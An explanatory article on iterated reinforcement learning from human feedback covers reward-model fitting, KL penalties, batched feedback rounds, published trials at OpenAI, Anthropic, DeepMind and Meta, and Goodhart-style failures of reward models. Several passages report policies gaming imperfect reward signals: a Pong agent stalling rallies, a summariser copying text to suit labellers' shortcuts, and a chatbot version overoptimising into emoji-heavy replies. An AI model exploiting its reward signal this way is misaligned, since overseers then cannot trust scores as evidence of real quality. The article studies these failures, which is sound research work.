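# Iterated RLHF and the ways its feedback loop breaks down

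## What is iterated RLHF, and what is it hoped to achieve?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People read pairs of answers and choose the better one. A second model learns from those choices to score answers, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. They use the method where good work is easier to recognise than to define, as with a helpful reply or a clear summary. Iterated RLHF repeats this procedure. The improved model writes new answers, people compare them, the scoring model trains again with the new choices, and the language model trains again on the new scores.

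RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert's continually revised textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), places it alongside training models to imitate worked examples and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. According to Lambert, as of 2026, leading models such as ChatGPT and Claude go through many rounds of training.

### Policies, comparisons and scores

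A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability and draws one. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer, so the model is a rule that assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to each possible answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. In reinforcement learning, such a rule is called a policy. The text the policy writes in response to a prompt is a completion. In most reinforcement learning, an agent's actions change the situation it faces next. Lambert points out that the setting here is much simpler, because the episode ends after the policy writes one completion to one prompt and receives a single score for the whole completion.

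A comparison records which of two completions to the same prompt a labeller preferred. The labeller may be a person or, in many experiments, a model standing in for one. Developers train a reward model on a large set of these comparisons. The reward model is usually a language model whose final layer they have replaced with one that outputs a single number, the completion's score $r(x,y)$.

Comparisons contain no numbers, so something has to connect a choice between two texts to a score for each. The standard link is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Under it, the probability that a labeller prefers completion A to completion B depends only on the gap between their scores:

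$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If two completions have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being chosen. The higher-scoring completion's chance rises to 73% with a gap of 1, 88% with a gap of 2, and more than 99% with a gap of 5. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices in the data as probable as possible under this formula, in practice by minimising the average of $-\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$. The loss on a comparison is 0.13 if the reward model puts the chosen completion 2 points ahead and 2.13 if it puts it 2 points behind, so confident mistakes raise the average a lot.

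The Bradley-Terry formula's predictions depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, and a score of 3 means nothing until something fixes the zero. If A scores 1 higher than B and B scores 1 higher than C, then A must score 2 higher than C, and the formula predicts an 88% preference for A over C, whatever labellers actually choose. People can also prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce those preferences. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats Bradley-Terry as a modelling assumption and doesn't claim that people really choose this way.

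One can at least check this assumption by taking all the pairs with a score gap near 1 and counting whether about 73% of the choices went to the higher score. Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons were very well calibrated, and those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons were slightly underconfident. The team was willing to trust the scores for completions like those in the training data, but was warier about other completions.

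### RLHF in a single pass

The usual template is InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that OpenAI built from GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how it was trained. About 40 contractors supplied the human data. They wrote example answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate these on about 13,000 prompts. This stage, called supervised fine-tuning, produces the starting policy. Labellers then ranked between four and nine completions for each of 33,000 prompts. OpenAI trained a reward model with 6 billion parameters on the pairwise comparisons in these rankings, and a ranking of nine completions contains 36 of them. Finally, OpenAI trained the starting policy against the reward model on 31,000 prompts that needed no human labels. It used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that raises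 the probability of completions that score better than expected and limits how far each update can change the policy.

The policy does not train on the score alone. The objective, leaving aside refinements, is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where the first term is the average score of the policy's own completions and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a reference policy, normally the starting policy. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average, over completions that the policy writes, of $\log[\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)]$. Its unit is the nat. Suppose the trained policy gives each of its completions ten times the probability that the starting policy gave it. The divergence is then $\ln 10$, about 2.3 nats, and with $\beta = 0.1$ it costs 0.23 points of score.

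The penalty keeps the policy close to the starting policy because the reward model's data come from completions that the starting policy wrote. Ouyang and colleagues added it to limit overoptimisation, which means continuing to train after higher scores stop bringing higher quality.

How much the penalty restrains the policy depends on $\beta$. Under the policy that exactly maximises the objective, each completion's probability is its probability under the reference policy multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. With $\beta = 1$, an extra point of score makes a completion 2.7 times as probable relative to its rivals. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about 22,000. Developers often choose far lower values. Bai and colleagues used 0.001 and reported divergences typically below 100 nats, which puts the whole penalty under a tenth of a point, and they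 suspected they could have done without it. At such settings, the policy presumably stays close to the reference policy mainly because developers stop training.

In this pipeline, people provide judgements only before the final stage. During that stage, the policy writes many completions that nobody reads, and the reward model scores them all. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) point out in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* that training moves the policy away from the starting policy, so the reward model ends up scoring completions unlike any in its data, which is a case of distribution shift. Ouyang and colleagues had already noted that one could repeat the comparison and training stages with the current best policy, although most of their own comparisons came from supervised policies.

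### A round of the loop

Iteration brings the labellers back once the policy has changed. A round, following the algorithm that Wolf and colleagues set out, goes like this:

1. The latest policy writes two completions to each of a set of prompts. In the first round this is the starting policy.
2. Labellers choose between the two completions, which yields a fresh set of comparisons.
3. The developers decide which comparisons to train on: the new ones alone, everything collected so far, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds.
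4. They train a new reward model on that data, beginning from the same initial checkpoint each time. They may use it alone or average it with the reward models of earlier rounds.
5. They train the policy against the resulting scores, with a KL penalty, and return to step 1.

Steps 3 and 5 leave developers with choices. Keeping every comparison preserves the information from earlier rounds, but the computation needed to train the reward model then grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Developers can start training the policy from last round's version, the original starting policy, or a blend of the two. Going back to the starting policy discards all the policy training done so far, but keeps the comparisons and whatever the reward model can learn from them. Continuing from last round's version saves computation, but carries the flaws the policy has acquired into the next round.

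Roughly every week for about five weeks, Bai and colleagues mixed new comparisons with old ones and trained new models on them. They deployed each new policy to the crowdworkers who supplied the comparisons.

Versions of the loop also differ in which policy the KL penalty measures distance from. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) formalizes the loop with every update measured against the original reference policy, so the penalty limits the total distance moved across all rounds. When Wolf and colleagues start a round from a blended policy, they measure the penalty from that blend, so the distance from the original can grow with each round.

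### What "online" means

Papers often call iterated RLHF "online", but they use that word for three procedures that differ in whether and when the reward model changes.

One meaning of "iterated RLHF" is the batched loop just described. Bai and colleagues called theirs "iterated online" RLHF. They acknowledged that this was an unusual use of "online", which normally implies updating the same model, because they trained a new one in each iteration. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that uses simulated labellers, calls batched rounds "periodic" RLHF. Its version collects 400 batches of 64 choices, or 25,600 comparisons, between retrainings.

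Asghari and colleagues reserve "online" for continuous updating, in which both the reward model and the policy change a little after every batch of 64 choices. Theoretical papers use even shorter intervals. Each iteration in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds one prompt and one comparison to a growing dataset before both models update, and *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) likewise describes the two as improving "in tandem". Continuous updating follows the same logic as batched rounds but gives the reward model less time to fall out of date. Asghari and colleagues note that periodic retraining brings larger gains as the period gets shorter, but each retraining requires computation, so they adjust the existing models instead of training new ones.

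The remaining usage of "online" comes from reinforcement learning, where it can mean that a policy learns from its own current output. PPO does this even in a single pass, since it samples fresh completions throughout training. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) uses the word in this sense for PPO run against a frozen reward model. This kind of training cannot correct the reward model, because nobody compares the fresh completions and the reward model is not updated.

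*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* distinguishes online from offline RLHF by whether the fitted reward model influences which data people label. It does so only in online RLHF, where it shapes the policy that writes the next completions for comparison. Batched rounds and continuous updating both have this feedback, but sampling against a frozen reward model does not. From here on, "iterated RLHF" means batched rounds unless the text specifies continuous updating.

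### The argument for iterating

Bai and colleagues proposed iterated RLHF because their reward models became less reliable at high scores, which they attributed to a shortage of high-scoring completions in the data. A policy trained to score well should produce many such completions. If people compare them, the next reward model should be more reliable at high scores, and training against it should produce a better policy. They hoped that repeating this would yield "progressively better PMs and policies" (PM, or preference model, is their term for a reward model), but presented the idea as a hypothesis.

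The reasoning resembles a proof by induction. Suppose a round begins with a reward model that correctly ranks the current policy's completions. If the round produces a better policy, and the next retraining produces a reward model that correctly ranks that policy's completions, then the next round begins in the same position but with a better policy. This inductive step holds only if four conditions are met.

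(a) The reward model correctly ranks the completions that the policy will reach within the round. The comparisons at the start of a round are of completions from the policy at that point. Training then changes the policy, and no new comparisons arrive until the round is over. Iterating reduces how far the reward model has to extrapolate, but it always has to extrapolate to some extent.

(b) New comparisons correct the reward model's errors on the completions the policy now produces. There must be enough new comparisons, they must be weighted heavily enough relative to the older data, and the reward model must be able to represent the correction without losing accuracy elsewhere.

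(c) The new completions differ enough for comparisons to be informative. A policy that always wrote its most probable answer would give the labeller two identical texts. Bai and colleagues worried about a milder version of this problem, because RLHF tends to lower a policy's entropy, the spread of its probabilities over different completions, so they collected comparisons from several snapshots of the policy at once. Asghari and colleagues use the most probable token at every step when they measure performance, but when they gather choices they draw each token from the five most probable so that the two completions differ.

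(d) Labellers' choices still track quality as completions improve. The labels are rough to begin with, since the InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Some differences in quality also take effort to notice. Bai and colleagues did not expect Anthropic's crowdworkers to do much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred completions containing web links that did not work. More comparisons of that kind would train the reward model to score completions with broken links highly more reliably.

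Any one of these assumptions can fail while the others hold, and satisfying one may make another harder to satisfy. Short rounds that change the policy only a little help with (a) because the policy stays near the reward model's data, but they may undermine (c) because the new completions resemble those that people have already compared. A failure may not show in the training score, which can keep rising even when the reward model has gone wrong. The next section covers how the loop has worked in practice, and the sections after that test the four assumptions in turn.

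### An illustration: choosing the length of an answer

A made-up example shows how much depends on (a) alone. Suppose an answer's true quality depends only on its length $L$, in hundreds of words, and equals $4L - L^2$. Quality rises as the answer gains the detail it needs, peaks at 4 when $L = 2$, and then falls as padding is added.

In each round, labellers compare answers slightly shorter and slightly longer than the policy's current length $L$, and they make no errors. The reward model is a linear function of length. It is fitted afresh to each round's comparisons, so its slope matches that of the true curve at the current length, which is $4 - 2L$. The policy then changes its length by that slope times a step size, which represents how hard the policy trains before the next comparisons arrive.

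Start with answers that are much too short, at $L = 0.5$, where the slope is 3.

| Round | Length with step 0.25 | True quality | Length with step 1 | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 1.75 | 0.5 | 1.75 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 3.44 | 3.5 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 1.63 | 3.86 | 0.5 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 1.81 | 3.96 | 3.5 | 1.75 |

With a step of 0.25, the loop behaves as its proponents hope. Each refitted line is flatter than the last, so the policy moves less each round, and its distance from the ideal length halves every time.

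With a step of 1, the policy jumps from 0.5 to 3.5. The straight line predicts a gain of 9 points, but the true gain is zero because an answer of 350 words is as bad as one of 50. Labellers now report that shorter answers are better, so the new line slopes down as steeply as the old one sloped up, and the policy jumps back to 0.5. It will alternate between the two lengths forever, even though every label is correct. Each round multiplies the distance from the ideal length by $1 - 2s$, where $s$ is the step size. The policy therefore converges for any step between 0 and 1, while a step above 1 makes the swings grow.

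Assumptions (b), (c) and (d) hold throughout. The comparisons are informative, the labellers are right, and each refit repairs the reward model at the length the policy has just reached. Assumption (a) fails, because a line's accuracy around 0.5 doesn't make it reliable at 3.5.

Taking smaller steps is one way to fix this. Keeping the old comparisons helps less than one would expect with this reward model. After the first jump, half of the pooled comparisons favour longer answers and half favour shorter ones, equally strongly, so the best straight line through them is flat and the policy stays at 3.5 for that round. A reward model that could fit a parabola would recover the true curve from the same comparisons and put the peak at 2.

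## Has the loop worked where it has been tried?

Policies trained on repeatedly refreshed comparisons have usually improved from one version to the next. This is weak evidence that the loop works, because a policy can also improve when developers collect more data, find better labellers or train for longer. A stronger test measures the policy against one that had similar training but no fresh comparisons. Three trials between 2017 and 2022 did this, one on games and simulated robots, one on short pieces of text, and one on a conversational assistant. The other accounts mostly describe how successive versions of a model performed, without such a control.

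### Games and simulated robots

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots without showing them the score. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and chose the better clip in each pair. A reward model learned from all the choices so far while the agent trained on the reward it predicted, so new clips kept coming from recent versions of the agent.

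To test whether later comparisons mattered, the team repeated the training with comparisons gathered only at the beginning. A program replaced the people and always favoured the clip with the higher true score. It supplied 700 labels for each robotics task and 5,500 for each Atari game. The agents did poorly, and some behaved strangely. On Pong, an agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it played extremely long rallies, repeating the same sequence of shots.

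The program made no mistakes, so poor judgement by labellers can't explain this. Christiano and colleagues attributed it to the change in the situations the agent encountered during training. A reward model fitted to the early clips captured only part of the true reward, and the agent maximised that part. An untrained Pong player hardly ever wins a point, so the early clips probably contained many examples of losing a point and very few of winning one. Assumption (a) failed here because the reward model couldn't rank behaviour that the agent hadn't yet produced when the comparisons were made. Gathering comparisons throughout training largely avoided the problem.

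### Summaries, style and copying

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) tried the same thing with language in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on four tasks. Two were style tasks, continuing a book passage either cheerfully or with vivid description, and two were summarising Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) and news articles (CNN/Daily Mail). Labellers saw four completions at a time and picked the best.

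In the continuous version, labellers judged the current policy's completions throughout training, and the team retrained the reward model 19 times, each time from a fresh start on all the labels collected so far. In the other version, labellers judged only completions from the original model, and the reward model stayed fixed once policy training began.

With 60,000 labels each, the version with continuous labelling beat the other version by 64% to 36% on Reddit posts and 65% to 35% on news articles. Three labellers compared the results for each of 1,024 texts per dataset, and the majority decided. The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit without explaining the difference. On the style tasks, with 5,000 labels each, the two versions tied at 50% on cheerfulness, and the continuous version led by only 52% to 48% on description.

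One explanation for the ties is that the style tasks were easy to learn. Policies trained on 5,000 and 20,000 labels collected in advance also performed about equally well, so the reward model seems to have learned most of what it needed from the first few thousand. That would leave little for fresh comparisons to correct.

The summarisation result is less certain than a sample of 1,024 texts would suggest. Sampling error in the choice of texts is only about 1.5 percentage points, but training runs also differ by chance. Repeating them with human labellers was expensive, and the team had no estimate of that variation, which may be large. On Reddit posts, the policy trained on 60,000 continuously collected labels was preferred only 40% of the time over one trained in the same way on 30,000. If a policy trained on half the data can appear to win by that much, a 64% win for fresh data is weak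 evidence by itself, although it is somewhat stronger because the results on both datasets favour fresh data.

Another problem was that the winning policy had learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which it did 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Labellers preferred its summaries to the human-written reference summaries on 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles, but they liked the first three sentences of the source even better. Copying did make the summaries accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset, 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries contained only claims the source supported, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained to imitate the reference summaries.

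Ziegler and colleagues told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying. They suspected that some labellers also used copying as a shortcut, since checking that a sentence appears in the source is much quicker than checking that a paraphrase is faithful. The continuous policy may therefore have beaten its rival partly because it better suited this shortcut. The same pool of labellers supplied the training labels and judged the final contest, so the contest couldn't reveal a bias they shared. This was an early warning about assumption (d), because fresh comparisons brought the policy closer to what labellers chose, which was not quite what the researchers wanted.

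Continuous labelling made such habits harder to catch. By the time the labelling company identified a careless worker, the reward model might already have trained on that worker's choices. The system was also hard to build and debug, because a fault in data collection, reward modelling or policy training stopped all three. For future work, the team recommended batched rounds, with the reward model frozen while the policy trained. Each batch could then take much longer to collect, leaving time to check it.

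### Anthropic's weekly rounds

In 2022, Bai and colleagues used weekly rounds to make up for the shortage of high-scoring completions in their data. Their base dataset contained 44,000 helpfulness comparisons of completions from a model that had not yet been through RLHF. Another 52,000 comparisons came from rejection sampling, in which the model wrote several completions, usually 16, and the team kept the one that an early reward model scored highest. The last 22,000, which the team called online data, used completions from the weekly RLHF policies.

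The final reward model, trained on all three kinds of data, gave the chosen completion the higher score in 74% of held-out base comparisons, 70% of rejection-sampled ones and 67% of online ones. Bai and colleagues concluded that better completions are harder to tell apart, and they took this as an encouraging sign about the quality of the online data. The decline is compatible with that reading, but the reward model had also seen fewer online comparisons than either other kind. These figures can't show how much the weekly retraining helped, because they don't include the accuracy on online data of a reward model that had never trained on any.

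The direct evidence for the loop comes from crowdworkers' preferences between policies. They clearly preferred the online policies to an earlier policy trained only on the other two sources, but the comparison was unfair because the online policies also had about 20% more data, better PPO settings, and a reward model that could process longer conversations.

Anthropic therefore ran a controlled comparison of two policies, using only helpfulness data. It trained the first against a reward model fitted to the 44,000 base comparisons. It trained the second against a reward model fitted to the same number of comparisons, split equally among base, rejection-sampled and online data. All other settings were identical. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy.

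The datasets were the same size and the settings were identical, so neither more data nor better tuning explains the advantage. Unless the two training runs differed by chance, it must come from the comparisons themselves. One possible explanation is the loop's rationale, that the mixture contained more high-quality completions and so the reward model learned to rank them better. But a third of the mixture was rejection-sampled data, which requires a reward model but no RLHF policy, and the experiment doesn't separate its contribution from that of the online data. The labels may also have been better, because the base data was collected first and Bai and colleagues warned that the quality of their crowdworkers probably rose during the project.

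The control also pooled the data from all five weeks. It supports the claim that the choice of completions to compare matters, but it can't show whether the fifth round added anything to the fourth.

Even with online data, the reward model overestimated the policy's progress. Crowdworkers preferred later snapshots to earlier ones, but by much less than the rise in score implied. Much of the discrepancy arose because the training and test conversations differed. During training, the policy wrote only the final reply in a conversation that other models had taken part in, whereas crowdworkers talked to the policies under test from the first message. The reward model gave lower scores in those live conversations. Fresh comparisons had not removed all distribution shift, because the prompts could differ as well as the completions. Bai and colleagues also used a split-data test to detect the reward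 model's errors.

### A playroom and two generations of Llama

In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) tried two rounds outside text, with agents in a simulated 3D playroom. A person gave an instruction, and the agent tried to carry it out. Two such episodes are hard to compare because the room, the instruction and the conversation may all differ, so labellers instead watched recordings and marked the moments when the agent made progress or went wrong. The reward model learned from each mark as a comparison between an earlier and a later point in the same episode.

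In the iterated trial, people asked the agent to build towers. An agent trained only to imitate people first took part in 55,000 episodes. The team trained a reward model on the labellers' marks for these episodes, then trained a new agent against that reward model. The new agent took part in 66,000 more episodes. The team retrained the reward model on both sets of episodes and used it to train another agent, starting again from the imitation agent's weights. When people judged the agents' attempts at a fixed set of test scenarios, each agent did better than the last, and the final agent succeeded more often than people did.

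Human judges measured this success, so it is stronger evidence than a rising reward-model score. However, the second reward model had more than twice as much data as the first. The trial didn't include a version in which the imitation agent supplied the extra 66,000 episodes, so how much of the gain came from using the improved agent's episodes is unknown. The trial also covered only one task and two rounds.

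Meta then used repeated rounds for a general-purpose chatbot. According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected more than 1.4 million human comparisons in weekly batches and trained five successive RLHF versions. Meta said it refreshed the reward models because their accuracy "can quickly degrade" when the policy starts to produce unfamiliar completions. It kept separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. Labellers compared completions from two model variants, which made the pairs more diverse. When one variant was the previous version, the same comparisons also served as a check for regressions.

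The versions improved by most measures. With GPT-4 as the judge, the last version beat ChatGPT in more than 60% of comparisons. Human raters, using a different set of prompts, rated the largest model about equal to ChatGPT, with 36% wins, 31.5% ties and 32.5% losses. To check that the policy wasn't just exploiting its own reward models, Meta also scored it with a more general reward model trained on public datasets. Meta saw no divergence between the scores and suggested that repeatedly updating the reward models might be helping to prevent one, but it did not report a run with a frozen reward model to test this.

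In the early rounds, Meta trained the policy to imitate completions chosen by rejection sampling. The third version became worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines in poems because it learned only from samples that the second had written. Meta then added the best samples from all earlier versions to the training data and reported that this fixed the problem, but gave no figures.

For the next generation, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds, each with new human comparisons. Meta trained the reward model on all the comparisons available at the time, but used only the latest batches for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a reward model's scores. As the model improved, Meta gave labellers more complex prompts aimed at its remaining weaknesses. That should help with assumption (c), since two good models may give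 equally good answers to an easy question.

### Monthly retraining in a deployed product

Meta has since published a much fuller account of a loop in use, *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026). It describes 15 versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Development started from Llama 3.1 and ran from January 2024 to April 2025. In each cycle, Meta collected conversations with the latest model, had annotators compare responses, retrained a preference reward model on the accumulated data, and trained a new policy. The goal was engagement, so annotators chose the more engaging response, which was not necessarily the more accurate or useful one.

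The paper reports the accuracy of four successive reward models on four batches of comparisons dated roughly a month apart. This table gives the results for comparisons in which annotators judged the last response in an existing conversation. Guessing would score 50%.

| Latest batch in training data | Accuracy on September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
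| September 2024 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October 2024 | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November 2024 | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December 2024 | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The September reward model was right on 72.5% of September's comparisons but only 57.2% of October's. Adding October's data raised its accuracy on October's comparisons to 72.1% and lowered its accuracy on September's by one point. The same thing happened in November and December. When annotators instead chatted with a character and judged each turn as it came, the previous cycle's reward model was right on only 50% to 55% of the next batch, and retraining raised this to between 63% and 67%.

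This is the before-and-after measurement that Anthropic's figures lacked. It supports assumption (b), at least in the sense that a retrained reward model can learn from a new batch without forgetting the old ones. The results are less encouraging for (a), because the reward model's accuracy on the *next* batch, which is closer to what matters during training, stayed low even just after a refresh. The policy's changes may not account for the whole drop, though. Annotators' questions changed, the product gained new features such as image generation, and some of the compared responses came from older policies or from specially prompted rewrites.

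Users nonetheless engaged more with most new versions. In week-long tests, Meta randomly assigned some users to the new model and others to the existing one. It measured how regularly users engaged at all (breadth) and how much those who did engage used the product (depth). Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch raised both, breadth by up to 8.8% and depth by up to 19.4%.

Those tests measure the effect of a whole new version, including changes that had nothing to do with the reward model. Letting users request images, for example, raised breadth by 1.7% in version 9. Nie and colleagues did isolate the effect of fresher prompts. They trained two policies from the same checkpoint, one on prompts from the latest model's conversations and one on prompts from earlier models'. The fresher prompts raised depth by 10.6% and breadth by 1.6%. This shows that the conversations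 used for policy training should be recent. It does not test whether the comparisons used to train the reward model should be recent too. An experiment with a frozen reward model would test that.

As at Anthropic, the reward model predicted larger gains than people confirmed. Before the public launch, human annotators preferred each new version to its predecessor 50.2% to 52.5% of the time, while the reward model scored it higher 53.6% to 57.6% of the time. The small gains still added up, and the human-judged win rate against GPT-4o rose from 37.4% for version 3 to 46.2% for version 7.

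Version 12 was the exception among the public releases. On prompts from users, the reward model scored its responses above those of the previous version 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful releases. In the live test, breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9%. The model had also begun to use far more emojis. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the policy into a region where the reward model was unreliable. They changed the annotation guidelines and the data, and from then on tried to keep the win rate below 65%. The next three versions raised engagement again. Regularly retraining the reward model had not prevented overoptimisation within a round, but the live test revealed it.

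Engagement is a poor guide to whether the loop would improve answer quality. Version 7 scored 50.5% on a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, while the general-purpose Llama model of the same size scored 68.0%. Meta was not trying to improve mathematics, so the lower score doesn't mean the loop failed at its goal. But a loop aimed at correct answers would depend on labellers who can recognise them, and these trials did little to test that ability.

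### Practice at other developers

Nie and colleagues show that one developer was still retraining a preference reward model about once a month in late 2024, for one social product. This doesn't show that ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini are trained the same way. Lambert says leading models go through many rounds of training, but a round may add worked examples or automatically checkable problems without any new human comparisons. Asghari and colleagues' work at Google DeepMind used simulated labellers, so it isn't evidence of how Google trains its products. Other multi-round experiments also use simulated labellers, and some developers let models judge their own completions, which is a different loop with different risks.

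Outsiders have complained before about how little developers disclose. *RLHF Workflow* (2024), which tried to give open-source developers a reproducible version of the loop, noted that the data, models and training details behind the Claude and Llama 2 results were not fully accessible. Nie and colleagues call the methods of commercial character chatbots such as Character.AI and Replika opaque. None of these accounts shows how often OpenAI, Anthropic or Google now retrains a reward model on fresh human comparisons, or how much worse their models would be if they stopped.

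## Why does a reward model misjudge the policy it has just trained?

At both Meta and Anthropic, the reward model overestimated how much the policy had improved. Assumption (a), that the reward model correctly ranks the completions the policy reaches within a round, can fail for two separate reasons. One is distribution shift, which occurs because training changes what the policy writes. The other is selection for error. Training favours high-scoring completions, and the reward model tends to have overrated the highest-scoring ones, even when they look just like its training data. People often confuse the two, but fresh comparisons should help much more with distribution shift than with selection for error.

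### Fitting the reward model to the wrong completions

An obvious response to an inaccurate reward model is to collect more comparisons. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains why this may not work if they all come from the starting policy. Suppose the reward model is too simple to match human judgement on every possible completion, so that fitting some completions better means fitting others worse. Let $\mathcal{L}_i(\theta)$ be the average loss of a reward model with parameters $\theta$ on comparisons of completions from the policy after $i$ updates. Let $\theta^\circ$ be the parameters with the lowest loss on the starting policy's completions, and $\theta^*$ those with the lowest loss on the current policy's. Then, simply because $\theta^*$ is the minimum,

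$$\mathcal{L}_i(\theta^\circ) \ge \mathcal{L}_i(\theta^*)$$

The two sides are normally equal only before the first update, while the current policy is still the starting policy. More comparisons from the starting policy bring the reward model closer to $\theta^\circ$, which is the wrong target, so even unlimited comparisons and training may fail to produce the best policy.

In the earlier example about answer length, a million comparisons of answers around 50 words long would fix the straight line's slope at almost exactly 3, but the line would be just as wrong about answers of 350 words.

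The argument applies only if the reward model is too simple to represent human judgement exactly. With unlimited data, a model that could do so would learn that judgement from the starting policy's completions alone, since a language model gives every completion some probability. Modern reward models are large neural networks, so simplicity may not be what limits them, but finite datasets cause much the same problem. If the starting policy writes a certain kind of completion once in a million attempts, a set of 100,000 comparisons has only an 18% chance of containing one. If it contains none, the score for that kind of completion depends entirely on how the reward model generalises from other kinds.

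The paper also demonstrates the problem on a toy task. Points in a square stand in for completions, the true reward is a bumpy surface over the square, and the reward model is a neural network with four hidden units. The reward model ranks pairs of the policy's points accurately at first, but its accuracy falls as the policy moves. The true reward rises for a while and then drops. The paper's remedy is to reweight the old comparisons, which the next section covers.

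A judge can stay reliable as the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes training a small Qwen3 policy on a judge's estimate of the probability that each answer was correct. An answer key withheld from the judge made it possible to check all 25,600 answers from each run. The judge's probabilities differed from the actual rate of correct answers by about 7 percentage points on average, half the error of a more conventional judge built on the same model. The gap between reward and truth stayed flat during training, and the average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. However, these answers were either right or wrong, and whatever makes an answer correct presumably carries over to new answers better than features that happened to go with labellers' choices.

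### Picking the completions with the luckiest scores

Even if the policy hasn't moved and the reward model is as accurate as it was on its training data, the highest scores will still be too high on average. A completion can score high because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and the completions with the highest scores are usually both good and overrated.

To see how much of a high score is real, write it as $X + Z$, where $X$ is the completion's true quality and $Z$ is the reward model's error. Measure both from their averages, and assume that they are independent and normally distributed. Guess that a fixed share $s$ of the score is real, which leaves a remainder of $X - s(X+Z)$. The guess is right if the remainder averages zero at every score. For normal variables this is the same as having no correlation with the score, so we need

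$$\mathrm{Var}(X) - s\,[\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)] = 0$$

and therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X+Z=c] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}\; c$$

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves this formula and shows that it holds approximately when quality is normally distributed and the errors are small and bounded, whatever the errors' distribution.

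If quality has a variance of 1 and the error a variance of 0.25, quality accounts for 0.8 of the variance in scores. A completion that scores 3 above average then has an expected quality 2.4 above average. The remaining 0.6 is error that appears only because we picked a completion with a high score. The reward model doesn't overrate completions in general, since its errors average zero over all of them.

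The share of a high score that reflects real quality can fall even if the reward model gets no worse. Suppose training makes the policy's completions more alike, so that the variance of quality drops to 0.25 while the variance of the reward model's errors stays at 0.25. Quality then accounts for only half of a score's distance above the average, so a completion that scores 3 above the new average is, on average, only 1.5 better in quality.

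The reward model would also look worse in a test. Under the same assumptions, it picks the better of two random completions 85% of the time when the variance of quality is 1, and 75% of the time when the variance is 0.25. A drop in accuracy from one round to the next can therefore come from a narrower spread of quality rather than from distribution shift, and this could explain why Anthropic's reward model was less accurate on comparisons from later policies. Meta's monthly figures look more like distribution shift, because accuracy recovered once the reward model had trained on the new batch, whereas a narrower spread would have kept it low.

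### Four kinds of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

In *regressional* Goodhart, choosing a high value of an imperfect measure also means choosing a high value of its error, which is selection for error. In *extremal* Goodhart, the choice leads to a region where the measure's old relationship with the goal no longer holds, which is how distribution shift causes harm. Manheim and Garrabrant call one variety of this "model insufficiency", in which someone learns a relationship that is roughly right in the region they observed and then optimises their way out of that region. A reward model too simple to fit everywhere is an example.

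*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation, and regards the regressional kind as the easiest to beat. If we know the variances of true quality and of the scoring error, we can multiply a score by true quality's share of the total variance to get an unbiased forecast of quality. This corrects the forecast but doesn't change the policy, because multiplying every score by 0.8 leaves the same completion at the top. No similar formula exists for extremal Goodhart, where the scores come from a region without data.

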